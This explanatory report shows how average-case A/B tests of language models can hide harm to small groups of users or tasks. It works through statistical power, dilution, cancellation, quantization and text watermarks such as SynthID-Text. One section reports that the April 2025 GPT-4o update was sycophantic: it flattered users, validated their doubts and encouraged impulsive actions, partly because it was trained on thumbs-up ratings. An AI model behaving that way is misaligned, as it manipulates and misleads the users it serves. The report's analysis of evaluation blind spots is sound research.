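# How average-case evaluations of AI systems miss harm to particular users and tasks

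## What an average effect says and what it leaves out

An average-case evaluation measures an AI system's performance by its mean score over many prompts or users. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, use such evaluations to decide whether to release a change. They compare the mean scores of the old and new versions, and usually release the new one if the mean has not fallen. This is an inexpensive and sound way to check average performance, but it can miss a concentrated harm, meaning a large loss for a small share of tasks or users. For example, a chatbot's poems can get much worse while its mean score barely moves, because few people ask it for poems.

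In this report, an intervention is the change being tested, which may be to a model's training, instructions, filters or way of selecting words. Where an intervention acts depends on how a model produces text.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a toy customer-service agent that has only four tokens to choose from, where a real model has tens or hundreds of thousands. From the text so far the model computes a score for each: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

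p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a pseudo-random number to select one token according to these probabilities, adds the token to the text, and starts again. Temperature controls how much the draw affects which token is selected. With the same four scores, the probabilities are as follows.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
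|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token nearly every time, which makes its output repeatable and, in longer texts, sometimes repetitive. Users cannot always change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that that model now ignores. The developer's choice then applies to every task, and it may suit some tasks better than others. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which the performance of methods for picking tokens depended strongly on the task.

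A decoding-time intervention leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only the last step, choosing a token from the model's probabilities. The text watermark in Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) is an example. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number ordinarily determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead, which leaves a pattern that someone with the key can check for. Anthropic says that this has no practical impact on quality, but some users dispute that.

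A training intervention changes the model itself, so scores shift, possibly on every prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. During one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

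### Comparing two versions

The standard way to test either kind of intervention on live users is a randomised comparison, or A/B test. Software randomly assigns each user to the current version (A) or the changed one (B) and records an outcome measure that the developer has chosen to represent quality. Because assignment is random, any systematic difference between the two groups' means must come from the change. The observed difference in means estimates the average effect. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google ran such a test on its Gemini chatbot, comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses, some with a watermark and some without.

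Experimenters settle for an average partly because they can't observe what a change did to any one person. As *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) explains, each user gets only one of the two versions.

Suppose that users rate 10,000 answers from each version and find 80.0% of A's answers satisfactory and 79.6% of B's. The estimated effect is a loss of 0.4 percentage points. The standard error, here about 0.57 points, measures how much this estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample of answers to another. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.7. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true effect over many valid tests,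 while any single interval either contains it or does not.

A result is usually called statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up no more than 5% of the time when the change had no effect and all the other assumptions of the analysis held. The loss of 0.4 points is not significant, since zero lies inside the interval, so the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But a true loss of 1.5 points would fit the data as well as a true gain of 0.7, and both would fit worse than the observed loss of 0.4. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials both observe a difference of 3 units, but only one result is significant, because its standard error is 1 and the other's is 2.

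A test's power, calculated in advance, is the probability that it will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. The test above has 80% power to detect a true loss of about 1.6 points, and less power to detect smaller losses. A test with little power to detect a harm will usually give a nonsignificant result whether or not the harm exists.

### Shares times effects

Sort all requests into slices, that is, defined subsets such as poetry, coding and translation, so that each request belongs to exactly one. If both versions face the same mix of requests, then

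average effect = (share of slice 1 × effect in slice 1) + (share of slice 2 × effect in slice 2) + … 

with the shares adding up to one. This is an identity, true of any mean and any way of slicing. It puts a single number on the left and as many unknown effects as there are slices on the right, so a great many different patterns of gain and loss produce the same average. Effects that differ between slices go by the name of heterogeneous effects, and they may differ in direction as well as size, which *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (2016) treats as common knowledge among people who run experiments.

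### Dilution

Suppose poetry makes up 1% of requests, and an intervention cuts the proportion of satisfactory poems from 80% to 70% without changing anything else. The average effect is 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.1 percentage points, so overall satisfaction falls from 80% to 79.9%. But someone who uses the model only for poetry gets one-eighth fewer satisfactory poems.

The test with 10,000 answers per version would almost certainly miss this. Its power to detect an average loss of 0.1 points is a little over 5%, hardly more than its false alarm rate. With ten million rated answers per version, the standard error would shrink to about 0.02 points and the test would clearly detect the loss. But a trivial loss spread evenly over every request would lower the average by the same tenth of a point, so the average would not show which kind of loss had occurred, however large the sample.

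An average limits how much a large slice can have lost. If no slice gained and the overall loss is at most 1.5 points, a slice with 30% of requests can have lost at most 5 points (1.5 ÷ 0.30). For a slice with 1% of requests, the same division gives a limit of 150 points, which rules out nothing on a 100-point scale.

Companies that run many A/B tests know dilution well. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, consider changes that reach only some users, such as a discount visible only to those who open an email. The overall effect is the effect on the users reached, multiplied by their share. When 5% are reached, comparing only those users and then multiplying by 5% cuts the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) roughly twentyfold, because the other 95% add noise and no effect. This requires knowing who was reached in group B and who would have been in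 group A, which may be easy for an email. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that experimenters do not always know which users qualify, and with language models it is often unclear which requests a change affects. Anthropic's watermark cannot affect the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", because only "Mathematica" fits, so such passages contribute zero to any effect it has. A change in training comes with no comparable rule for identifying the requests it leaves alone, so somebody has to guess which ones it might have damaged before anyone can look at them separately.

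### Cancellation

If an intervention improves half of all tasks by 5 points and worsens the other half by 5, the average effect is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0. Measuring the average with a bigger test would not reveal the harm, because the true average is zero.

Many of a model's answers can change even when its average score barely does. This can happen when engineers compress a model by quantization, which stores its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlike in an A/B test, both versions can answer the same benchmark questions, so researchers can count the answers that changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0–2%, but with every scheme except one, many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them. Rababah, Qamar and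 colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate that if a model scores 60% before and after compression, the proportion of questions that both versions get right could in principle be anywhere between 20% and 60%. At the low end of that range, 40% of all questions go from right to wrong with no change in the score.

The flips balance surprisingly well, given that there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to near-ties. An answer tends to flip when the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, which is more common among wrong answers. On a broad knowledge test, compressing one 70-billion-parameter model changed 5.0% of its originally correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

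Flips on their own are weak evidence of concentrated harm. If near-ties are scattered at random over subjects, each user loses some good answers, gains about as many, and ends up no worse off. There is some reason to think the damage is more uneven than that. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that compression to 4 bits reduced a model's confidence in the right answer, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure. A user who mostly asks such questions would be at greater risk of harm.

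When one group's gains cancel another group's losses, the result is harder to dismiss as reshuffling. In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis, David Holtz and colleagues randomised small-business owners' access to a business adviser built on GPT-4. There were 640 participants, according to Columbia Business School, where Holtz is a professor. The experiment tested access to an AI system, while the other examples here involve changes to one, but the averaging works the same way. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no statistically significant average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference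 seems to lie in which advice they acted on. The figures for each group are less certain than the contrast between them, and the lack of a significant average effect does not establish that the average was zero. Still, a developer looking only at the average would have seen little reason to worry about the struggling owners.

### A measure that cannot register the harm

Dilution and cancellation both describe losses that the outcome measure records in the slice where they occur. If the measure misses those losses, every term in the identity is wrong, and dividing the data into smaller slices does not correct the error.

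OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows how this can happen. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI had run its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new model. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, then began to withdraw it within days. It later concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem. People often like agreement, so these ratings can rise as the model's behaviour gets worse. The update had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training, so part of the test measured something the training had directly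 encouraged.

### When there is no harm

A developer may report no measurable loss whether a change hurts some users or none, and many changes probably are harmless. With 10,000 ratings per version, the test finds no significant difference 95% of the time for a harmless change, and about 94.6% of the time for a change that lowers poetry scores by 10 points and affects nothing else. The figure is also 95% if gains elsewhere exactly offset the harm, or if the ratings cannot register it. Someone who gave even odds that the change would damage poetry should therefore still give about even odds after reading that the test found no significant difference.

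## What a claim of no quality loss rests on: the case of text watermarks

A developer that reports no loss of quality may be relying on a mathematical proof, an experiment or the impressions of its own staff. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what the developer compared, which prompts it used, who judged the results, and what guarantee, if any, extends beyond the test. Text watermarks are a good example because the leading method comes with a proof as well as test results, and people have argued at length over both.

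*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, a text watermarking method that Google uses in Gemini. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Instead of drawing a single token from the model's probabilities, SynthID-Text draws many and runs a knockout tournament between them.

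1. A hash function combines the four preceding tokens with a secret key to produce a number, the seed. It looks random, but the same tokens and the same key always give the same seed.
2. From the seed, the software derives 30 hidden scores for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each score is 0 or 1, with equal chance.
3. The software draws a pool of candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear in the pool many times.
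4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first score goes through, and a random choice breaks ties.
5. The winners meet in new pairs, where the second score decides, and so on until one token remains. That token becomes the next one in the text.

Each round halves the pool, so three rounds need 8 candidates and 30 rounds need 2^30, a little over a billion. The software can calculate each token's chance of winning directly, so it doesn't need to draw a billion tokens. On one model, the tournament added 0.57% to the time per token.

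Someone with the key can check a text by recomputing the hidden scores of its tokens and averaging them. Watermarked text should average above 0.5 because tokens with high scores are more likely to be chosen, while other text should average about 0.5. The check requires neither the prompt nor the model.

### A worked example

*Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026) explains the method using the example of a model completing the sentence "My favorite fruit is". The model gives mango a probability of 65%, banana 20%, coconut 10% and papaya 5%.

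Take a single round, with two candidates and one hidden score per fruit. If papaya alone has a score of 1, it wins whenever at least one candidate is papaya, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If every fruit except papaya has a score of 1, papaya wins only when both candidates are papaya, and the probability of that is 0.05² = 0.25%. In general, a fruit's chance of winning is

p × (1 + g − G)

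where p is its original probability, g is its hidden score, and G is the total probability of all the fruits that have a score of 1. The table applies this formula to four of the 16 possible patterns of scores.

| Fruits with a score of 1 | Mango | Banana | Coconut | Papaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papaya only | 61.75% | 19% | 9.5% | 9.75% |
| All except papaya | 68.25% | 21% | 10.5% | 0.25% |
| Mango only | 87.75% | 7% | 3.5% | 1.75% |
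| All except mango | 42.25% | 33% | 16.5% | 8.25% |

The first two rows average exactly 65%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and so do the last two. This is because every pattern has an equally likely opposite, with the zeros and ones swapped. The swap changes the bracket from 1 + g − G to 1 − g + G, and the mean of those is 1. Papaya's chance therefore averages exactly 5% over all 16 patterns.

A second round applies the same formula, with new scores, to the probabilities from the first round. This widens the range. After three rounds, papaya's chance can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. But no round changes the average, so it is still the same after 30 rounds.

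Someone who knows the scores can still detect the mark. In a single round, both candidates are the same fruit 47.5% of the time, and the winner then scores 1 half the time. When the candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. Overall, about 63% of winners score 1, compared with 50% of ordinary draws.

### What the proof guarantees

A watermark is non-distortionary if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over the secret random values. Researchers had used the term in several senses, and Dathathri and colleagues separated them into levels. The weakest is single-token non-distortion. For every token w, with the average taken over all seeds r,

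average of P(w | r) = p(w)

The fruit example satisfies this, and Dathathri and colleagues prove that the tournament satisfies it for any probabilities and any number of rounds, as long as each match has exactly two competitors. With three or more competitors, the watermark is easier to detect, but it becomes distortionary and somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

A guarantee about single tokens does not extend to a whole response. If the same four tokens recur in a response, they produce the same seed, which favours the same next token again, and the text can fall into a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used, and when one comes up again it makes an ordinary draw. This gives single-sequence non-distortion. For any prompt x and any complete response y, with the average taken over all keys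 k,

average of P(y | x, k) = p(y | x)

The strongest level, K-sequence non-distortion, extends the equation to K responses taken together:

average of [P(y₁ | x₁, k) × … × P(y_K | x_K, k)] = p(y₁ | x₁) × … × p(y_K | x_K)

Each factor on the left also depends on the earlier prompts and responses. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the underlying theorem that any sampling method that is non-distortionary for single tokens becomes K-sequence non-distortionary if the software stores its contexts across the last K responses. A larger K takes more computation and leaves more of the text unwatermarked. Google's researchers mostly used K = 1, which clears the stored contexts after every response.

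Even with K = 1, this is a stronger guarantee than an A/B test can give, because it holds for each prompt separately, so gains on coding can't offset losses on poetry. If every possible sonnet is as likely with the watermark as without it, then any measure applied to one sonnet at a time, such as a thumbs-up or a demanding poet's verdict, has the same expected value either way.

However, the guarantee holds on average over keys, and a provider may use one key for a long time. For a particular prompt, that key may make a slightly better or slightly worse opening more likely, and the effect is the same for everyone who sends the prompt. Different contexts get unrelated scores, so these effects should largely average out over a varied set of prompts. The proof also assumes that the hash function's output is as good as random and that the engineers implemented the method correctly.

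### Ten versions of a poem

With K = 1, the proof covers one response at a time. Someone who asks for ten versions of a poem gets ten responses under the same key, and their joint probability can change even though each one's probability does not. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge "some reduction to inter-response diversity", meaning that answers to the same prompt differ somewhat less from one another.

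The reduction comes from shared seeds. All ten versions follow the same prompt, so the four tokens before the first word are the same each time, and so are the hidden scores. Suppose the model finds two opening words equally likely. Without the watermark, two versions would start with the same word 50% of the time. After one tournament round, the words' chances are still 50–50 if their scores are equal. If the scores differ, the chances become 75–25, and two versions agree 62.5% of the time. On average, they agree 56.25% of the time. Repeating the calculation for 30 rounds gives at least 89%. A theorem restated in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* shows that a round always raises the expected rate of agreement, unless one token was already certain.

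Once two versions differ in their last four tokens, their scores are unrelated, and they continue independently until the same four tokens appear in both. Much of the variety in a long poem may therefore survive. A model that rewrites its own draft is at greater risk of losing variety, because the new version will share many short phrases with the old one.

A watermark can meet the single-token guarantee and still reduce variety. Gumbel-max sampling, a related scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, is also non-distortionary for single tokens. But *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same prompt and key always produce the same output, so someone who asked for ten poems would get the same poem ten times. Sander and colleagues' own watermark, developed at Meta, switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. According to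 Google's researchers, SynthID-Text keeps more variety than Gumbel-max does for a given ease of detection.

Losing variety can hurt someone who picks the best of several attempts. Suppose each poem has a 20% chance of being good. Ten independent poems then have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one good one, while ten identical poems have a 20% chance. The average quality is the same in both cases, so rating responses one at a time would show no difference. SynthID-Text must fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on its settings and how often the provider changes the key.

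### Google's tests

Google ran a live A/B test of the watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Both rates are shares of the feedback that users gave, so they add up to 100% and amount to a single result (the mismatch between 0.01 and 0.02 is presumably rounding). Responses that nobody rated count towards the 20 million but not towards the rates, so the rates might not have changed if the watermark had made people less inclined to press either button. The smallest loss the experiment could have detected depends on the number of ratings, especially in subsets such as poetry, but the article's account of the experiment gives only the number of responses.

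Dathathri and colleagues also had human raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side, using a smaller, openly available model, Gemma 7B-IT. The answers responded to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for explanations of several sentences. Raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This is a better test of writing than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button because raters could compare both answers. But it tested only explanations, and raters asked about correctness and helpfulness may pay little attention to rhythm or tone.

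In automated tests on several models, the watermark also made no significant difference to scores on standard benchmarks or to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.

These results are unsurprising because all the tests used the single-sequence version of SynthID-Text and looked at one response at a time, which is the situation where the theorem already predicts no loss. The tests are mainly useful for checking that the software does what the theorem assumes. The ratings would probably have revealed a serious fault in the live system, but they might well have missed one that made the prose slightly blander.

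### What Anthropic says about Claude

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from launch. In a fuller statement on 14 August, Anthropic reports that internal testing found no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, and cites Google's live experiment and side-by-side study in support.

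The statement omits almost all the details a reader would need to assess the internal testing: the number of responses, the tasks, who or what judged creativity, and whether the test covered one response per prompt or several. "No impact" could describe the result of a large blind trial with professional writers or of a few employees reading responses for an afternoon.

Google's results are from other models, two years earlier, so they are only indirect evidence about Claude. The theorem applies much more directly because it holds for any probabilities a model produces, but only if Claude's watermark meets its conditions. Anthropic describes a method that "only changes the source of the randomness used to pick among words", which suggests a non-distortionary version. Anthropic does not give the number of competitors per match, which determines whether the theorem applies. It also does not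 say how long the software stores used contexts or how often the key changes, both of which affect how similar ten poems will be.

### The dispute over quality

The announcement drew angry responses from writers. The technology blogger John Gruber objects in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. A careful writer would have a reason for choosing between "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity", similar as they are. Gruber wants a model to pick the best word every time. A watermark must sometimes make the best word less likely, so in Gruber's view it makes text worse by definition, and the only open question is by how much.

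404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's example, in which it supposedly matters little whether the weather is "overcast" or "grey". It also argues that the people who judged quality to be unchanged were data scientists and people who use chatbots to write for them, when they should have been people who care about writing. It cites two answers from Google's side-by-side study, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing".

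Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, replies that there was never an original text for the watermark to spoil. Before the software draws a response, there are only possible responses with different probabilities. The watermark uses a different source of random numbers to pick one, and a reader without the key cannot tell the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same argument at greater length but concedes that if a model's output were fixed, a watermark would have to make it at least slightly worse.

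Aaronson adds that nearly all the possible responses are about equally good. Anthropic's remark about "overcast" and "grey" relies on a similar idea. Writers have good reason to reject this idea, but the defence does not depend on it. Suppose "jumped" is clearly the wrong word in some sentence, and the model gives it a probability of 30%. The model will write the wrong word 30% of the time without a watermark, and just as often, on average over keys, with a non-distortionary one. The objection about synonyms therefore applies to drawing words at random, which chatbots already did without watermarks.

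Gruber's argument does fit another kind of watermark. The article describes a scheme in which a secret key sorts words into a green list and a red list, and the software makes green words a little more likely. It compares the effect to a crooked coin that lands on one side 51% of the time. Such schemes exist, and they are distortionary. They add a fixed amount to the score of every green word before the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities. Adding 2, the setting that *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* used when testing one of these schemes, multiplies a word's weight by about 7.4. If each fruit in the earlier example has an even chance of being green, mango's probability averages 56.5% over all 16 patterns of green and red, down from 65%, and papaya's averages 6.9%, up from 5%. The most likely word loses probability to less likely ones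 even after averaging over keys, whereas in the tournament the gains and losses cancel exactly. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that the confusion came from an online explainer Gruber had recommended, which demonstrates a red–green scheme.

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, Gruber accepts that models choose words at random and that this improves their prose. He infers that a watermark must make the text at least slightly worse because its randomness serves another purpose. This does not follow, since a random number's purpose does not affect which word it selects. Gruber says he is open to being proven wrong and asks why the companies have not published examples.

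Gruber is still right that thumbs ratings are a poor test of prose, since few people would press thumbs-down because a chatbot recommended bananas when pineapple would have suited the sentence better. For single responses, the proof makes up for this weakness, but only if Anthropic's version meets the proof's conditions, which readers have to take on trust. Mowshowitz goes too far in writing that Google's experiments prove the watermark does not reduce quality, because an experiment can only put an upper limit on the size of a loss. Neither Mowshowitz's post nor Aaronson's discusses people who ask for several versions of a text, the one group that Google's own paper gives some reason to worry about. Gruber would also object to a secret mark that did not harm quality, but quality tests can't settle that objection because it is about consent.

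### Tests by outsiders

A fair test of whether a watermark lowers quality needs many pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked responses, and a measure of how much unwatermarked responses differ among themselves. Two unwatermarked responses to the same prompt also differ, and one will usually be better, so publishing a few pairs of examples, as Gruber asks, would not settle the question.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They could not test Claude because users cannot switch its watermark off. Instead, they applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary form, to two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one watermarked response and two unwatermarked ones. The second unwatermarked response used different random numbers and served as a control. They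 decided beforehand the largest difference they would count as equivalence.

The prose results were well within those limits. The watermark lowered perplexity by an average of 0.3% on both models, while changing only the random numbers shifted it by 0.0% on Gemma and 1.5% on Llama. Another AI model compared the responses blind and called most pairs a tie. It gave the watermarked version an overall win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% would mean no preference. But these are averages over 500 English prompts of mixed kinds, and an AI judge may not reliably measure the qualities Gruber cares about.

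The researchers also had the models write programs for 364 coding problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. This 3.1-point loss is statistically significant, and its confidence interval extends slightly beyond the five-point limit that Nemecek and colleagues had set, so they did not establish equivalence for code on Llama.

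This is odd, because the theorem predicts no loss on average over keys. The cause could be chance, a flaw in the software, or the particular key. Code constantly repeats the same short sequences, so one unlucky set of hidden scores could affect many programs at once. Running the test again with several other keys would show whether this had happened. The test measured the success rate of single attempts. A programmer who generates ten solutions and keeps one that works would care more about how often at least one of the ten passes, and a loss of variety would appear first in that rate.

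Other evidence comes from related watermarks or informal tests. Sander and colleagues report no perceptible difference in quality across 6,000 human comparisons in five languages, but they tested Meta's watermark. Goedecke, in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, describes an online quiz in which 278 people tried to pick out SynthID text in ten questions. They averaged 3.92 correct answers, compared with 3.33 expected from random guessing. But the watermarked text was the first option in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first option would have scored six. The quiz also tested whether people could recognise the watermark, and a reader who doesn't recognise it might still like the text less.

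In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found that no public tool could compare the quality of Claude's watermarked text with that of an unwatermarked version. Anthropic could allow this comparison by publishing matched outputs from the same model with the watermark on and off, which the researchers say would take little more than changing a setting. Testing for lost variety would also require several responses to each prompt, all generated under one key.

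## Which tasks to test separately

A developer could divide a chatbot's requests into thousands of slices, but testing them all would be expensive, and some would look damaged by chance. The developer can make the list much shorter by first asking what the intervention changes about the output and which tasks depend on it. For example, the proof for non-distortionary watermarks rules out damage to tasks where the user takes a single response, so the developer only has to test tasks that need several responses to the same prompt. Few interventions come with a proof, but three features of a task make damage more likely.

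### Tasks that need an unlikely word

A line of poetry can depend on a word that few readers would predict and that the model also gives a low probability. Any change that shifts probability towards the most likely words will make that word rarer. Lowering the temperature does this directly, as in the customer-service example. Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like, can have a similar effect if people like familiar wording. Compression is a risk because rare words appear less often in the training data, so small errors in the model's stored numbers may affect those words more.

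Technical terms are vulnerable to watermarking in a different way, because the correct term is often the model's first choice and a near-synonym may be wrong. Suppose the model gives the correct term a probability of 70% and a looser one 30%. A red–green watermark that adds 2 to the scores of green words would cut the correct term's probability to 24% if only the looser term were green, and raise it to 95% if only the correct term were. If each word has an even chance of being green, the correct term's probability averages 65%.

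A non-distortionary watermark cannot make the right word less likely on average over keys. Neither can a filter that only blocks certain requests, because it doesn't change the wording of any other answer.

### Tasks whose quality lies across a long text or many texts

Style emerges over paragraphs, from the rhythm of the sentences, the changes of tone and how often the writer repeats a device. A story can be monotonous even if every sentence in it is good. Similarly, twenty good ideas from a brainstorming session are worth little more than one if they are all alike.

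Preference training is probably the main cause of lost variety between responses. It typically rewards answers one at a time, so a model isn't penalized for giving everyone the same well-liked answer. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more alike, and a new standing instruction, such as to be brief, can change the style of every response. The only risk from a non-distortionary watermark is less variety between responses. Losing variety does little harm on tasks with one right answer, such as sums, where much of the variety consists of mistakes.

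### Tasks where an early choice commits the rest

Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so a bad start can spoil what follows. An essay that opens with a weak claim will probably go on to defend it, and a proof that relies on a false step fails however good the rest is. Small losses of reliability therefore add up. If a model gets each step of a 50-step proof right 99% of the time, the whole proof is right 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 98% per step, the figure is 36%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models that reason at length often do correct their errors, so their losses should be smaller.

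Compression, a higher temperature and distortionary watermarks can make individual steps in an argument less reliable. Preference training can teach the model to open by agreeing with the user, which can damage an argument from its first sentence. Lowering the temperature usually won't harm a proof, and a non-distortionary watermark shouldn't either.

The tasks most exposed to harm are those where one or two words determine the whole answer, such as answering a yes-or-no question or choosing whether to help or refuse.

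### Evidence on preference training

A language model first learns to continue text from a vast body of writing. Researchers call the model at this stage a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often comes next.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, while the base model came much closer to an even spread. The models also played 500 games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to their probability of choosing each move. The larger base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15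 percentage points, compared with 50 points for Meta's own post-trained version.

West and Potts also had people make 720 comparisons between pairs of four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons. The poems came from the base model and two post-trained ones. On every topic, the poem ranked most original came from the base model, and the poem ranked most pleasant came from a post-trained one. If the three models were equally original, the chance of a given model winning all four topics would be 1 in 81. But each model contributed only five poems per topic, and the result concerns only the top-ranked poem on each topic, so it is weak evidence about a model's typical poem.

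People tended to prefer more pleasant poems (an average rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences were almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08). Training on people's preferences could therefore make poems more pleasant and less original, and a test that asked people which poem they preferred might show an improvement.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety in a model's answers through the stages of training. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to generate 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, for a version trained to reason before it answers and one trained to answer directly.

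| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Preference training is therefore only part of the cause. In the version that reasons first, most of the variety was already lost by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which used examples from just two other models. Versions that skipped both of those stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety.

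Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the task. In creative writing, 16 stories written for the same prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories before post-training and about 2.6 after it. Yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore helps a user who wants one story but may not help one who wants 16 different stories. On school mathematics problems, variety almost disappeared, but the share of attempts with the right answer rose from 56% to 93% in the version that reasons before answering.

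Answers from different companies' models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so someone who asks several chatbots for ideas may get less variety than they expect. The study compared finished models, so it cannot show that preference training made them alike, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

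These scores also look more alarming than they should. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original study compared them with scores for pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, which are about 0.1. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. For pairs of this kind, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, the paper found a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

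Nobody has a matching set of human answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time used a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so just as often. The researchers tried to collect human responses but suspected that most submissions had come from language models.

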